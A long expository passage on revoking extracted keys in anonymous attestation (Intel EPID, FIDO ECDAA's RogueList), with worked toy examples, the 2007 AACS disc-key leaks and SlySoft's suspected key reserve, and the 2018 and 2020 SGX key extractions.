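Listing a chip's *f* lets every verifier recognize which of its stored signatures came from that chip, and two verifiers can pool what they find. A bank usually knows its customer's name, so if the same laptop had attested to the bank and to a film service, the two companies could now link the name to the viewing history. Signature-based revocation doesn't have this effect, because the listed tag doesn't reveal *f* and the chip's other signatures stay as unlinkable as before.

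For simplicity, the formal model in the 2007 paper leaves out this loss of privacy, as the DAA model had done. In its idealised system, revocation has no effect on old signatures, although in the real protocol a revoked member's signatures become linkable. Brickell and Li describe the people who lose their privacy as corrupted users who reveal their private keys. That description fits people who break open their own players to copy films, but hardly fits someone whose laptop was attacked by malware.

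An authority can't add a chip to this list without the chip's private key, even if it knows that an attacker has opened the chip. This protects honest owners from an authority that wants to spy on them, but it equally protects an attacker who keeps the key secret.

### What the unforgeability theorem covers

Brickell and Li's proof that nobody can forge an EPID signature doesn't cover extracted keys that haven't been revoked. The details of the definition show why they had to exclude these keys.

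In the game that defines unforgeability, the adversary can demand the key of an honest chip, which represents extraction, or enrol a chip of its own. The challenger, who runs the system, has a copy of the key in both cases, because the adversary must send the challenger the key of any chip it enrols. A new valid signature wins the game only if one revocation list or the other already covers each key the adversary holds.

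Without that condition, any adversary could win by extracting one key and signing with it, because a verifier can't distinguish two parties who hold the same secret and run the same algorithm. No scheme would then count as secure. The condition is therefore mathematically reasonable, but it is strict. It fails if an attacker holds two keys and the authority has revoked only one. The revoked key still fails verification, but the attacker can sign with the other.

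The security game also makes recovering an extracted key look easier than it is, because the challenger always knows which keys the adversary holds, while a real attacker has no reason to disclose them.

Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, use a newer game that is closer to the real situation and follows a model Sanders and Traoré proposed in 2021. The adversary may enrol chips and keep their keys secret. Each time it produces a new valid signature, the game adds that signature to the signature list, and the adversary must try again with the longer list. If it controls *n* chips, it wins only by producing *n* + 1 accepted signatures. In a secure scheme, each secret key can therefore produce at most one accepted signature before the list blocks it.

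That guarantee covers keys that nobody has recovered, but it holds only if somebody lists every bad signature as soon as it appears. A clone's signature looks like any other, so an authority would normally have no reason to list it until something else went wrong. If the disc-copying program turns up six months after the extraction, the attacker has been able to produce signatures for all of that time.

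### Whether Intel knew the keys

An issuer that already has a copy of a chip's key doesn't need to recover it from an attacker. Whether Intel ever had a copy depends on how the chip got its key, and Intel's documents describe two methods.

Many chips got their keys at the factory. In its developer article, Intel writes that the issuer "creates, distributes, and then destroys" the members' private keys. For its own products, Intel fused a 512-bit number into the Management Engine, a subsystem of the processor. Other manufacturers could order keys in bulk from a subsidiary, the Intel Key Generation Facility. According to Intel's guide for these manufacturers, the facility generated a private key for each device and the manufacturer fused it in. The introduction to Intel's EPID software describes both this bulk generation and a join protocol for members added later.

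SGX used a blind join. In a paper on SGX attestation, Intel states that it never knows a member's private key. An enclave on the machine generated the key at random and ran the join protocol with Intel's server. The EPID keys that researchers extracted from SGX machines in 2018 and 2020 were generated this way.

For the factory keys, the issuer knew each secret for a while, and the owner had to take its word that it had then destroyed its copy, since an outsider can't check whether a company has deleted a file. The blind join mathematically prevented the issuer from ever learning *f*. Only the blind join fully meets the requirement that Brickell and Li set in 2009, that the issuer know none of the members' keys and have no database of them.

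If an issuer had kept the factory keys and learned from a laboratory's invoice which chip an attacker had opened, it could look up that chip's key and list it the same day. In the disc-copying case, where nobody knows which chip the attacker opened, the issuer could take the stored tag (*B*, *K*) and try every *f* in the database until *B*^*f* equalled *K*. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, a single processor core would test 4.5 billion keys in just over five days, and a thousand cores would need less than eight minutes. In practice the search would be shorter, because an EPID signature identifies the signer's group of chips.

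This would let the authority revoke a secretly extracted key whenever it had a suspicious signature or chip. But the issuer could run the same search on any customer's signature without the customer ever finding out. Brickell and Li deliberately left this tracing power out of EPID, and their anonymity theorem would no longer apply. A thief who copied the database could also clone every chip whose key it contained.

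The issuer had no such shortcut for the SGX keys. Intel defines its private-key list as the keys it knows are compromised because someone has given them to Intel. The signature list is for keys it only suspects are compromised.

### The order of the checks in Intel's software

Intel published a software kit with which companies could build their own EPID verifiers. According to the documentation from Intel, the verifier goes through the checks in this order:

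1. It checks the signature with the group's public key.
2. It looks for the whole group on a list of revoked groups.
3. It tests the tag against the private-key list.
4. It checks the signer's proofs against the signature list.
5. It compares the tag with the verifier's own blacklist.

The verifier consults the lists only if the signature is valid. If the group is on the first list, the verifier stops and reports that. If the private-key test finds a match, it doesn't go on to the signature list. The last list works only with basenames and requires no extra proofs from the chip. It is for signers that a verifier distrusts without having enough evidence to ask the issuer to revoke them.

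The issuer tries to keep the signature list short because every entry slows down signing for all members of the group. Before adding a signature, the issuer checks whether it was made with a key on the private-key list, and if so, leaves it off. When someone submits an extracted key, the issuer also removes any signatures made with that key from the signature list.

Recovering a private key can let the issuer remove several entries from the signature list at once. Suppose the attacker in the disc-copying case had obtained content keys for three different programs before the issuer listed anything, and investigators then traced each program to its own request. The issuer would list three signatures without being able to tell that one private key had made them all. If it later recovered that key, it could replace the three entries with one on the private-key list, and honest chips would no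 longer have to prove that they hadn't made those signatures. Recovery is therefore useful even after signature-based revocation has stopped the clone, and it also reveals the clone's past activity.

Intel's developer article suggests that when a group has too many revoked members, the issuer should create a new group, move the uncompromised members into it, and revoke the old group. Verifiers can then ignore the old group's other revocation lists. This could exclude even a compromised key that nobody suspects, but only if the issuer can tell the original chip from its clone when issuing new keys. If the issuer relies on EPID signatures alone, the clone can request a new key too.

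### Current research

Intel no longer uses EPID to attest SGX enclaves. Intel's *Attestation Services* lists a method based on ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm, as the only remote attestation SGX supports. Cryptographers still work on EPID, partly because a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone with such a computer could compute *f* from a tag. This would let the authority obtain the keys it lacks, but it would also expose the signatures of every honest chip.

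Jeudy and Sanders build their scheme on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. The chip multiplies its secret *s* by a value that it derives from a fresh random seed, and adds a small error *e*:

c = H(seed) · s + e

To test a signature against a listed secret *s′*, the verifier subtracts H(seed) · s′ from *c*. The remainder is only the small error if *s′* is the signer's secret, and is almost always large otherwise.

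The scheme uses long polynomials, but the principle is the same with single numbers modulo 97. If H(seed) = 35, *s* = 8 and *e* = 2, the chip sends *c* = 35 × 8 + 2, which is 88 modulo 97. A verifier who tries the listed secret 8 subtracts 35 × 8 from *c*, gets 2, and rejects the signature because the result is close to zero. Trying 6 instead gives 72, which is 25 away from zero modulo 97, so the verifier accepts.

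This test adds nothing to the length of a signature, however many keys the authority has listed. The signature list, by contrast, adds roughly 5 kilobytes per entry to every signature an honest chip makes. Jeudy and Sanders estimate that a signature takes about 118 kilobytes without the list, 170 kilobytes with ten entries and 5.3 megabytes with a thousand. They have not implemented the scheme yet, but signatures in an earlier lattice version took about 850 megabytes. If quantum computers force a move to schemes like this one, recovering a key and taking its signatures off the list will shorten honest chips' signatures much more than it does now.

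The signature list also creates a risk that the private-key list doesn't, because the chip computes its answer from data that a verifier sends. In a carelessly designed lattice scheme, a dishonest verifier could alter a tag from one of the chip's earlier signatures, put it on the list, and learn something about the chip's secret from the reply. Jeudy and Sanders therefore make the chip check whether it produced any of the listed inputs, and refuse to sign if it did.

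They keep the private-key list only for compatibility with earlier EPID systems, and call it "very unclear" how anyone fills it in practice, since only the chip knows its key. This slightly overstates the problem, because anyone who extracts a key also knows it and can report it. But they are right that the scheme itself, nineteen years after the first EPID paper, still gives the authority no way to obtain the key.

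They also mention a way to revoke a known chip without its key. When each chip registers, the issuer could store the data needed for a signature-list entry with the chip's identity. In the discrete-logarithm schemes, this would be a tag on a base reserved for joining. A TPM already sends the issuer such a value when it joins, but DAA has no signature list to put it on. The 2007 version of EPID included revocation on the issuer's recommendation as a third type, but the 2010 version dropped it. In the 2010 version, the issuer receives only *C*, in which the random *y′* masks *f*, so it has nothing to list.

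A registered tag would let an issuer block a chip's clones once it discovered that an attacker had opened that chip, even if the attacker never revealed the key. The issuer still couldn't trace the chip's signatures, because matching the registered tag with a later one would require solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. But it would need evidence other than the signatures to identify the chip, and an attacker who buys a second-hand laptop for cash and opens it at home may leave none.

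## The RogueList in FIDO ECDAA

When the FIDO Alliance adapted direct anonymous attestation for website logins, it kept the list of extracted keys but left out repeat counting and signature-based revocation, which can work against a key that nobody has recovered. FIDO's scheme, ECDAA (elliptic curve direct anonymous attestation), therefore depends more on key recovery than the TPM and EPID schemes do.

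### What an authenticator attests

A FIDO authenticator is a device, such as a USB security key or a chip inside a phone or laptop, that logs its owner in with a secret key instead of a password. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains WebAuthn, the browser standard for these logins. The latest version, *Web Authentication* (2026), separates registration from authentication. At registration, the authenticator creates a new key pair for that website and sends it the public key. At each later login, the authenticator signs a challenge with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the stored public key.

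Anyone can write a program that generates key pairs, so a website can't tell from a public key alone what kind of device holds the private key. With attestation, the authenticator signs the new public key with a separate attestation key, which proves that the login key comes from a particular model of authenticator. An employer might accept only models that keep login keys in protected hardware, where malware on a laptop can't copy them.

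In FIDO's basic scheme, each batch of authenticators shares one attestation key, so an attacker who extracts it from one device can imitate any device in the batch. The FIDO Alliance considers this risk especially relevant when devices protect the key mainly against malware and less against physical attacks.

*FIDO Metadata Service* (2026) specifies how websites learn of such an extraction. The FIDO Alliance publishes a signed file with an entry for each authenticator model. An entry can carry the status "attestation key compromise" along with the certificate of the affected batch. If the entry names no certificate, websites should refuse all new registrations from the model. In either case, websites reject genuine devices as well as fake ones.

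The Alliance also considered the TPM's older solution, a privacy certification authority, but the authority would have had to certify every login key separately. In ECDAA, the authenticator deals with an issuer only once in its lifetime.

### The credential and its disguise

Each authenticator has its own secret, which FIDO calls *sk* (the *f* of the earlier schemes). The issuer has two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and publishes X = P2^x and Y = P2^y, where *P2* is a fixed element of a mathematical group. The issuer must use a separate public key for each authenticator model, partly because some authenticators, such as TPMs, can't put their model name in the message they sign.

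To join, the authenticator and issuer do the following:

1. The issuer picks a random element *B* of another group and sends the authenticator what it needs to compute *B*.
2. The authenticator picks *sk* at random and returns D = B^sk, with a proof that it knows *sk*.
3. The issuer checks that the device is genuine, computes A = B^(1/y) and C = (A · D)^x, and sends back *A* and *C*.

The four elements (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) are the credential. If the authenticator sent them to websites unchanged, they would identify it everywhere. For each registration it therefore picks a new random number *l* and raises all four to that power:

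R = A^l, S = B^l, T = C^l, W = D^l

Raising all the elements to the same power changes them but preserves the relations between them: *R* to the power *y* is *S*, (*R* · *W*) to the power *x* is *T*, and *S* to the power *sk* is *W*. The pair (*S*, *W*) is the tag that a website tests against the list.

The small group from the earlier examples, the powers of 3 modulo 23, can show this. Let the issuer's secrets be *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, and let *B* = 3. The authenticator has *sk* = 9, the key an attacker extracted and kept secret in the first example.

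| | A or R | B or S | C or T | D or W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 12 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| First registration, l = 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| Second registration, l = 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

Someone who knows *y* can check the first registration by computing 6^3, which is 9 modulo 23. A website doesn't know *x* or *y*, so it uses a pairing and the issuer's public key instead.

A website verifies a registration in this order:

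1. It looks up the issuer's public key for the model that the device claims to be.
2. It checks that *R*, *S*, *T* and *W* belong to the right group and that neither *R* nor *S* is 1.
3. It checks the proof that the signer knows the exponent between *S* and *W*. The proof also covers the website's identifier and the new login key, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.
4. It checks that e(R, Y) = e(S, P2).
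5. It checks that e(T, P2) = e(R · W, X).
6. For every *sk′* on the RogueList, it computes S^sk′ and rejects the registration if the result is *W*.

With the keys 5 and 7 on the list, step 6 gives 8 and 4 for the first registration and 12 and 8 for the second. None of these equals the *W* of its registration, so the website accepts both. If the list also contained 9, step 6 would also give 2 (the remainder of 9^9) for the first registration and 13 (the remainder of 4^9) for the second. These equal the *W* values, so both registrations would fail.

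### How the issuer can revoke without the key

According to the FIDO Alliance, an authenticator's *sk* can be added to the RogueList if it has leaked, and websites check the list. The Alliance expects the issuer to check revocation by other means, which depend on where the authenticator joins.

If an authenticator joins in the factory, the Alliance assumes that nobody has compromised it yet. If it joins remotely, the issuer must already have a way to recognise the individual device, such as a TPM's endorsement key. The issuer can then refuse a device it knows an attacker has opened. The Alliance calls refusing devices this way more flexible than the RogueList because the issuer doesn't need *sk*.

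But the issuer can refuse a device only before giving it a credential. Once a device has joined, it registers at websites without the issuer's help, and so does a clone with the device's *sk* and credential. If an attacker buys an authenticator that joined in the factory and extracts its key a year later, the issuer can no longer refuse it a credential, even after learning its serial number.

The issuer receives *B* and *D* when the device joins. If it stored them with the device's serial number, it would have the kind of registered tag that Jeudy and Sanders propose for revoking a known chip without its key. FIDO's signatures contain no proof that could use such a tag, because the scheme has no signature-based revocation. The stored pair would be useful only after somebody recovered the key, when the issuer could look for the device whose *D* equals *B*^*sk* and warn its owner.

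The issuer also cannot look up the secret in its own records, as it could if it had kept a database of factory keys. In FIDO's joining algorithm, the authenticator generates *sk* itself. The issuer would have to compute *sk* from *B* and *D*, which is the discrete logarithm problem again. Even on the weakest curve in the specification, which the Alliance now advises against using, this would take roughly 2^96 steps, far more than an issuer could perform.

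### What a website can't see

ECDAA uses no basename, the agreed text that makes a TPM send the same value on each visit, so every registration has a new *S* and *W*. If clones of one authenticator used its extracted key to register ten thousand accounts at one website, the website couldn't distinguish them from accounts registered by ten thousand separate devices.

The Alliance left out the basename for privacy. An authenticator uses a different login key at each website so that websites can't link their users, and the attestation has to be just as unlinkable. A basename made from the website's own name would nearly meet this requirement, since it would link only accounts that a user registered there with the same device. It would let the website count the attestations made with each key, but someone who keeps a second account there under a pseudonym would lose privacy.

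Without counting or signature-based revocation, an authority that suspects clones but hasn't recovered the key can only withdraw trust from an issuer's public key. This shuts out every new registration from that model, unless the vendor has divided the model among several issuer keys. ECDAA was supposed to prevent this problem, which batch keys also have, but it does so only when somebody recovers the extracted key.

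### Accounts that already exist

Websites check attestation only at registration. The Alliance notes that ECDAA "plays no role" at login, and the login steps in the W3C standard use only the stored public key. If an attacker registers a hundred fake authenticators before the Alliance lists their key, all hundred accounts still work afterward. A listed EPID key, by contrast, stops working the next time a service requests an attestation from the clone.

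A website can fix this if it keeps the tags from its registrations and tests them again whenever the list grows, as an EPID verifier can with old signatures. On a 256-bit curve, *S* and *W* take 65 bytes each, so a million registrations would need only 130 megabytes, but the website has to plan for this storage. W3C lets a server keep the attestation data so that it can verify the signature again later, but storing it is optional, and a server that hasn't kept the data can't retest its registrations.

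Retesting would also flag the account of the original device's owner, since the owner's device and the clones share one *sk*. Each list entry gives the date it takes effect, but the attacker may have extracted the key long before then, so the website can't use the date to separate the owner's registration from the clones'.

Closing all the flagged accounts would be harsh. The attestation key and the login keys are separate, so an attacker who copied only the attestation key can't log in as the owner. However, the website has lost its assurance about the hardware. An employer might reasonably ask everyone with a flagged account to register a new authenticator, while an online shop might do nothing.

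### Who publishes the list

The metadata service distributes the RogueList through a model's entry, which can include the list's web address and a hash of its contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. The FIDO Alliance signs the file that contains the hash, so a website can check that it has the list the Alliance intended. The list format dates back at least to the Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2017).

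FIDO's arrangement is more organised than the TPM's rogue list, which nobody was specifically responsible for sending out. But the Alliance doesn't say who should compile the entries. Its definition of an entry has two fields, the secret key and the date, and a note that the key "must be known" to revoke the device, but there is no explanation of how anyone would learn the key. The Alliance adds that it will remove an entry if the authenticator is no longer rogue. It's hard to see how this could happen with a leaked key, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

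Listing a key doesn't take effect everywhere at once, because each website decides how often to fetch the metadata file, or whether to use it at all. On its developer page, the FIDO Alliance suggests downloading the file once a month and caching it, because the data rarely changes. A website that downloaded the file the day before a key was listed might accept clones for another month. Monthly updates may be frequent enough for the names and security features of authenticator models, but they are slow for revoking a key that anyone can use.

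Listing a key can even increase the number of people able to use it, because the metadata file is public and the list contains the secret itself. Anyone who copies *sk* still needs a credential for it, but any old registration from that device contains one. The values (*R*, *S*, *T*, *W*) in the registration satisfy the same equations as (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*), so they work as a credential for the same *sk*. Someone with one website's registration records could therefore clone the device and use the clone at any website that ignores the list or has an old copy. This adds little danger if the attacker had already published the key, but creates a new danger if an investigator had recovered it quietly.

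### WebAuthn drops ECDAA

All this seems to have remained theoretical. WebAuthn at first allowed ECDAA attestation, but in August 2018 the security consultancy Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2018) criticised WebAuthn's cryptography, called for changes before the standard became final, and advised developers not to implement ECDAA yet.

In *Remove ECDAA?*, Bart de Water (2020) asked the WebAuthn working group on 28 April whether to remove ECDAA. He had found no support for it in the source code of Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome) or Firefox, and no sign of it in FIDO's metadata service. As far as he could tell, nobody had addressed the criticisms from 2018 either. He suggested removing ECDAA, as the group had recently done with other features that nobody had implemented.

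Mike Jones (2020) replied the next day that ECDAA was "already unusable" in WebAuthn. The working group had decided not to register an identifier for it in COSE, the format that WebAuthn uses to name signature algorithms. On 27 May 2020, the group accepted a change by Adam Langley, a Google engineer, that deleted ECDAA from the draft of the next version of WebAuthn (*Remove mentions of ECDAA*, 2020).

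De Water and Jones gave the lack of implementations, the unanswered criticism and the missing identifier as reasons for removing ECDAA. Neither mentioned revocation, so the removal isn't evidence that the RogueList had failed. There was probably never a key to put on it. De Water searched as an outsider and wouldn't have found a company using ECDAA privately in its own apps, but the metadata service was empty, so websites had no public RogueList to download in April 2020.

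The FIDO Alliance kept ECDAA after WebAuthn dropped it. It published a new review draft, *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2021), and a proposed standard in 2022. The January 2026 metadata specification still defines the RogueList, with two sample keys dated June 2016.

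## Copy-protection keys: what happens when attackers keep extracted keys secret

The TPM and FIDO lists may never have contained a real key, so they can't show how attackers respond to revocation. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, offers better evidence, although it is not anonymous attestation. A disc player uses secret keys to decrypt films. It doesn't sign anything or prove to a distant verifier that it is genuine. The authority that runs AACS issued the players' keys, so it doesn't need to recover an extracted key, only to learn which of its keys the attacker has.

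Copy-protection keys share some features with attestation keys. An extracted player key works in any program, and the authority can disable it without disabling other keys. But the authority must first identify the extracted key, which it can do if the attacker publishes it.

### How new discs shut out a player

*Renewable Traitor Tracing* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2007) describes the media key block, a header on every disc. (Both worked at IBM, one of the eight companies that founded AACS.) The block contains many copies of a "media key", encrypted under different players' device keys. A player decrypts one of these copies and uses the media key to unlock the film. To revoke a player, the authority issues a new block from which that player can't get the right media key.

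A separate copy of the media key for each of a billion players would not fit on a disc, so players share keys in groups. In a simplified version with eight players, each player has its own key, one it shares with its neighbour, one shared by its group of four, and one shared by all eight. To shut out player 6, the authority encrypts the media key under three keys: the one for players 1 to 4, the one for players 7 and 8, and player 5's own. The real arrangement is more elaborate and gives each player a few hundred keys.

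Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a series of blog posts by the computer scientists Ed Felten and J. Alex Halderman, points out that revocation affects only new discs. A revoked key still opens every disc it opened before. A published AACS key is therefore still useful after revocation, whereas a published attestation key is useless with any verifier that has it on its revocation list.

### Publication and revocation in 2007

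In January 2007, hackers obtained several title keys, which each unlock one film, and the keys appeared on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers*. In mid-February, someone calling himself Arnezami published a more powerful "processing key", which a player calculates from its device keys.

Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) reported on 19 February that this one key could apparently decrypt every disc on sale. All the discs listed the same 512 processing keys, and each player could calculate only one of them. The authority could therefore learn from the leak only that Arnezami's player was among some 0.2% of all possible players. If the authority had used different sets of keys on different discs, Arnezami would have had to publish many keys, and each would have narrowed the search further.

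The device key itself followed on 24 February. *AACS Device Key Found* (henrypijames, 2007), a post on the news site Slashdot, reported that a member of an enthusiasts' forum had found the key of WinDVD 8, a program for playing discs on a PC.

The authority now knew which program to revoke, but revoking it immediately would also have stopped honest users from playing new discs with it. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a reporter who called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used WinDVD or a rival program, PowerDVD. The software makers therefore replaced their players first. On 6 April Corel, WinDVD's publisher, told customers that it was releasing a security update because hackers had illegally obtained software keys. matome (2007) reposted the notice on a DVD forum in *Mandatory WinDVD software patch*. The licensing body, AACS LA, announced that it had worked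 with manufacturers to expire the old keys, and that customers could get new ones through an online update before the new discs arrived.

The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the WinDVD key appeared. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to the licensing agreement, which required the authority to give manufacturers ninety days' notice before revoking their keys. Even without that clause, producing and shipping discs would have taken at least several weeks.

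Some customers got the new discs a few days early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, the company SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to copy the new discs.

### What SlySoft kept to itself

SlySoft, based in Antigua, sold software for defeating copy protection. *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (19 February 2007) quotes Peer van Heuen, one of SlySoft's lead developers, as saying that the company's method worked with all known titles and didn't have much in common with how individual enthusiasts had discovered keys. He didn't say what the method was.

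The timing of the May update is well documented, but the explanation is an inference. Princeton CITP wrote that SlySoft had "apparently" extracted a key from a different player, kept the attack secret, and switched to that key only when the authority had blacklisted the others. That would explain how SlySoft could respond before the discs were officially on sale.

SlySoft may not have had a key in reserve when the first keys leaked. Corel had released its updated player on 6 April, which gave SlySoft almost six weeks to extract a new key from it or from another player. AnyDVD might also have relied on a weakness that didn't require a player key, and van Heuen's statement doesn't rule this out. If SlySoft did have a secret key, its silence doesn't prove that it feared revocation. It had a commercial reason not to publish the key, because free programs could then have done what its customers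 were paying for.

SlySoft later announced that its program could also handle Blu-ray films with the fourth version of the media key block, according to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*. The article also mentions other HD DVD and Blu-ray cracks that had recently appeared in forums, so the first round of revocation hadn't ended public attacks.

The designers of AACS thought that attackers might hold keys back. Jin and Lotspiech (2009), in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection*, consider attackers who use one player's keys until the authority revokes them and "keep other identities in reserve". They also consider attackers who use several players' keys at once so that it takes longer to identify any one player. Jin and Lotspiech assume these strategies to test their method and don't attribute either to a real group.

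### Tracing a player from its output

When an attacker sells a copying program without publishing the key it uses, the authority can still identify the key by testing the program. Princeton CITP illustrates the method with a website that decrypts disc headers for visitors. The authority submits a fake header that only half of all players can decrypt, and the result shows which half the site's key came from. It then repeats the test, halving the remaining group of players each time. If the site uses a single extracted key and decrypts every header it can, about thirty tests would identify one player among a billion.

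The authority could test a program like AnyDVD in the same way. Princeton CITP expected that the authority could examine the program and work out which player SlySoft had cracked. It could then look up that player's keys in its own records and exclude them from new discs, without having to extract the key from the program.

Tracing becomes much slower if attackers combine keys from many players. For a program containing keys from 100 players, Jin and Lotspiech estimate that the tracing method then in use would need over 100 million tests. They say this would take 15 years, but at their assumed rate of one test a minute it would take about 190.

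Some attackers distribute only the decrypted film, not a key or a program. AACS uses "sequence keys" to trace them. The studio puts several slightly different versions of a few short passages on the disc, with each version encrypted under a different key. A given player can decrypt only one version of each passage, so the combination in a pirated copy is evidence of which player decrypted it.

Jin and Lotspiech give an example in which 15 passages of a film have 16 versions each. These combine into 256 versions of the whole film, any two of which differ in at least 14 passages. If each version of a passage lasts two seconds, the extra video comes to 450 seconds, within the studios' limit of 10% of the disc. Many players get the same version of one film, but the authority assigns versions differently for the next. If one player out of a billion made all the copies, the first film would narrow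 the suspects to about four million, the second to about 15,000, the third to about 60, and the fourth normally to one.

Attackers can make tracing harder by splicing together copies from several players. The authority then needs more films and has to find the smallest set of players that could have produced them. In the original design, tracing new players also became harder as the authority revoked old ones. Jin and Lotspiech reported in 2009 that with typical settings it could handle only about 40 compromised players, and that their improved version could handle 10,000.

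It isn't clear that either version ever caught anyone. In February 2007, Princeton CITP had not seen sequence keys on a single disc and couldn't understand why the authority had required every player to support them but didn't use them. Jin and Lotspiech say that AACS adopted their improved method, but they tested it in simulations on a laptop, not against real attackers. With four million simulated users, finding all 100 colluding players took an average of 600 tests, far fewer than 100 million. Tracing also couldn't have made revocation immediate, because studios ordered media key blocks long before the discs reached shops.

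Anonymous attestation can't use this kind of tracing. The tracing works in AACS because the authority gives players different keys and records which player has which. An issuer has no such record when chips join without revealing their keys, so a clone that uses random bases can sign any number of times without revealing which chip its key came from.

### Does revocation discourage publication?

A post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series models the contest mathematically. An attacker cracks a new player every *C* days on average. Copy protection earns a studio the most money when a film is new, and its value then declines exponentially, with *L* as the time constant in days. When the attacker uses a cracked player to copy films, the authority can identify and blacklist it. The attacker's best strategy is to hold back a newly cracked player until enough films have come out since the last blacklisting,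 and then use it on all of them. The studios end up with a fraction of the protection's value equal to roughly

C / (C + L)

If the attacker cracks a player every three weeks and *L* is twelve weeks, the studios keep 3/15, or a fifth. Felten guessed that *C* would be measured in weeks and *L* in months. One reader objected that top-selling DVDs stayed on the sales chart for five weeks at most, so *L* might be only two or three weeks, in which case the studios would keep about half. Felten told a reader that it would rarely make sense for an attacker to stockpile several cracked players.

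In this model, the attacker waits for the best moment to use a key, because using it reveals it. The model assumes that the authority can always identify a player from heavy use, but in anonymous attestation it usually can't. An attacker with an attestation key can therefore use it immediately, as long as he doesn't publish it or let a verifier count or trace his requests.

Revocation can also cause an attacker to publish keys he had kept secret. Princeton CITP's *AACS* series describes an attacker who keeps his device keys secret but releases title keys for a few films every week. If the authority finds out which player he cracked and blacklists it, he no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret. He can publish them and open every older disc, so the authority may do better not to blacklist the player. An attacker is less likely to publish under EPID's signature-based revocation.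 In Brickell and Li's disc-copying example, publishing the attestation key would let the server find the attacker's earlier requests, so he would have a reason to keep it secret even after he could no longer use it.

The events of 2007 show that the threat of revocation doesn't stop everyone from publishing keys. AACS's ability to revoke keys was publicly known. BetaNews' *HD DVD User Claims to Have Bypassed AACS Encryption* quoted the AACS documentation on revocation while discussing Arnezami's discovery, and the WinDVD key was published anyway. But people who published AACS keys gave up less than someone publishing an attestation key would, because their keys still opened all the older discs.

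An attacker who wants to keep using an extracted key has a strong reason not to publish it, and that reason is stronger in anonymous attestation than in AACS. SlySoft's conduct is consistent with this, but it is a single case, and SlySoft also had a commercial motive. The 2007 record cannot show how common secrecy was, because attackers who kept their keys secret mostly left no dated evidence, unlike those who published.

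## Intel SGX: EPID keys extracted in 2018 and 2020

In 2018 and 2020, university researchers extracted EPID keys from computers with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and reported the attacks to Intel. Unlike SlySoft, the researchers had no business that depended on keeping the keys secret, so Intel could probably have obtained the keys by asking. The private-key list will probably never be easier to use than it was then, but Intel's main response was to issue new keys to every affected machine.

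### How an EPID key vouched for an enclave

The processor encrypts an SGX enclave's memory and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. SGX was meant to let a company run a program on a computer it doesn't control, such as a customer's laptop or a rented server, and trust that program with a secret. But the company must first know that the enclave is real, since the computer's owner could be simulating one and reading everything in it.

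Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, in *SGAxe*, describe how a company checked this with EPID:

1. The processor writes a report that contains a fingerprint of the enclave's code.
2. Another enclave on the same machine, which Intel supplies, verifies the report and signs it with the machine's EPID key. The signed report is a "quote".
3. The company sends the quote to Intel's attestation service, which checks the signature and the revocation lists.
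4. The service returns a verdict signed with Intel's own key.

Intel was therefore the issuer, the revocation authority and the verifier. It could enforce a new revocation list entry for every company at once, whereas a FIDO website might wait a month to download one. Intel's service also received every quote. The TPM's privacy certification authority, in a similar position, had counted each module's requests, but Intel couldn't count each machine's quotes when machines signed with random bases.

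In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used an attack of the same name to obtain genuine attestation keys, then used the keys to make false quotes that a remote party accepted. In 2020, van Schaik and colleagues used the SGAxe attack to obtain a genuine key from a fully updated machine, and Intel's service accepted their false quotes.

To make the forgery obvious, the SGAxe researchers replaced the code's fingerprint with the words "This enclave should not be trusted". They filled another field with the start of "Mary had a little lamb". Intel's service returned a signed "OK". This was correct under EPID's rules, because the key was genuine and Intel hadn't revoked it. The researchers also used the extracted key on a second computer that couldn't pass attestation by itself, and the service identified it as the first computer.

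Version 3 of the service returned "OK". Version 4 would have added a warning that the enclave might need extra protection in its software. But Intel returned that warning for nearly all its machines at the time because of a different flaw, so it would not have distinguished the forgery from a genuine attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues note that the messaging app Signal already treated the warning as "OK".

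### One key and a group of millions

Van Schaik and colleagues argue that EPID's anonymity "severely compounds" the damage from an extracted key. They write that in unlinkable mode, a single key is enough to forge signatures for an entire EPID group, which contains millions of processors.

An extracted key doesn't give the attacker the keys of the other processors or let the attacker read their enclaves. But a forged quote could have come from any member of the group, so a company that knows about an extraction but can't identify the key has to either accept the fake machines or turn away millions of honest ones. If Intel recovers the key and adds it to the revocation list, the company can trust the rest of the group again. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) write in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that one leaked key can serve any number of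 fake machines "until revoked by Intel".

Two examples in the SGAxe paper show that the danger added by anonymity depends on the service. Town Crier used SGX to supply outside data to blockchain contracts. A contract could guard against one compromised machine by querying several, say seven, and taking the majority answer. If the machines' signatures are unlinkable, an attacker with one key can pose as all seven. With a separate certificate for each machine, the attacker's seven answers would all carry the same certificate, and the contract could count them as a single answer.

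Signal planned to use an enclave to find which of a user's contacts were also on Signal, without letting the company read the user's address book. A dishonest server operator would need only one fake enclave to collect the contacts of everyone who connected to it. Giving each processor its own certificate wouldn't prevent this, because a phone that accepts any genuine Intel processor would still accept the fake. But anonymity makes the extracted key harder to revoke afterwards.

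Van Schaik and colleagues qualify their warning by noting that unlinkable signatures weren't the recommended default. Intel offered a "random base" mode and a "name base" mode on its page for new subscribers, and called the second "preferred to protect against compromise".

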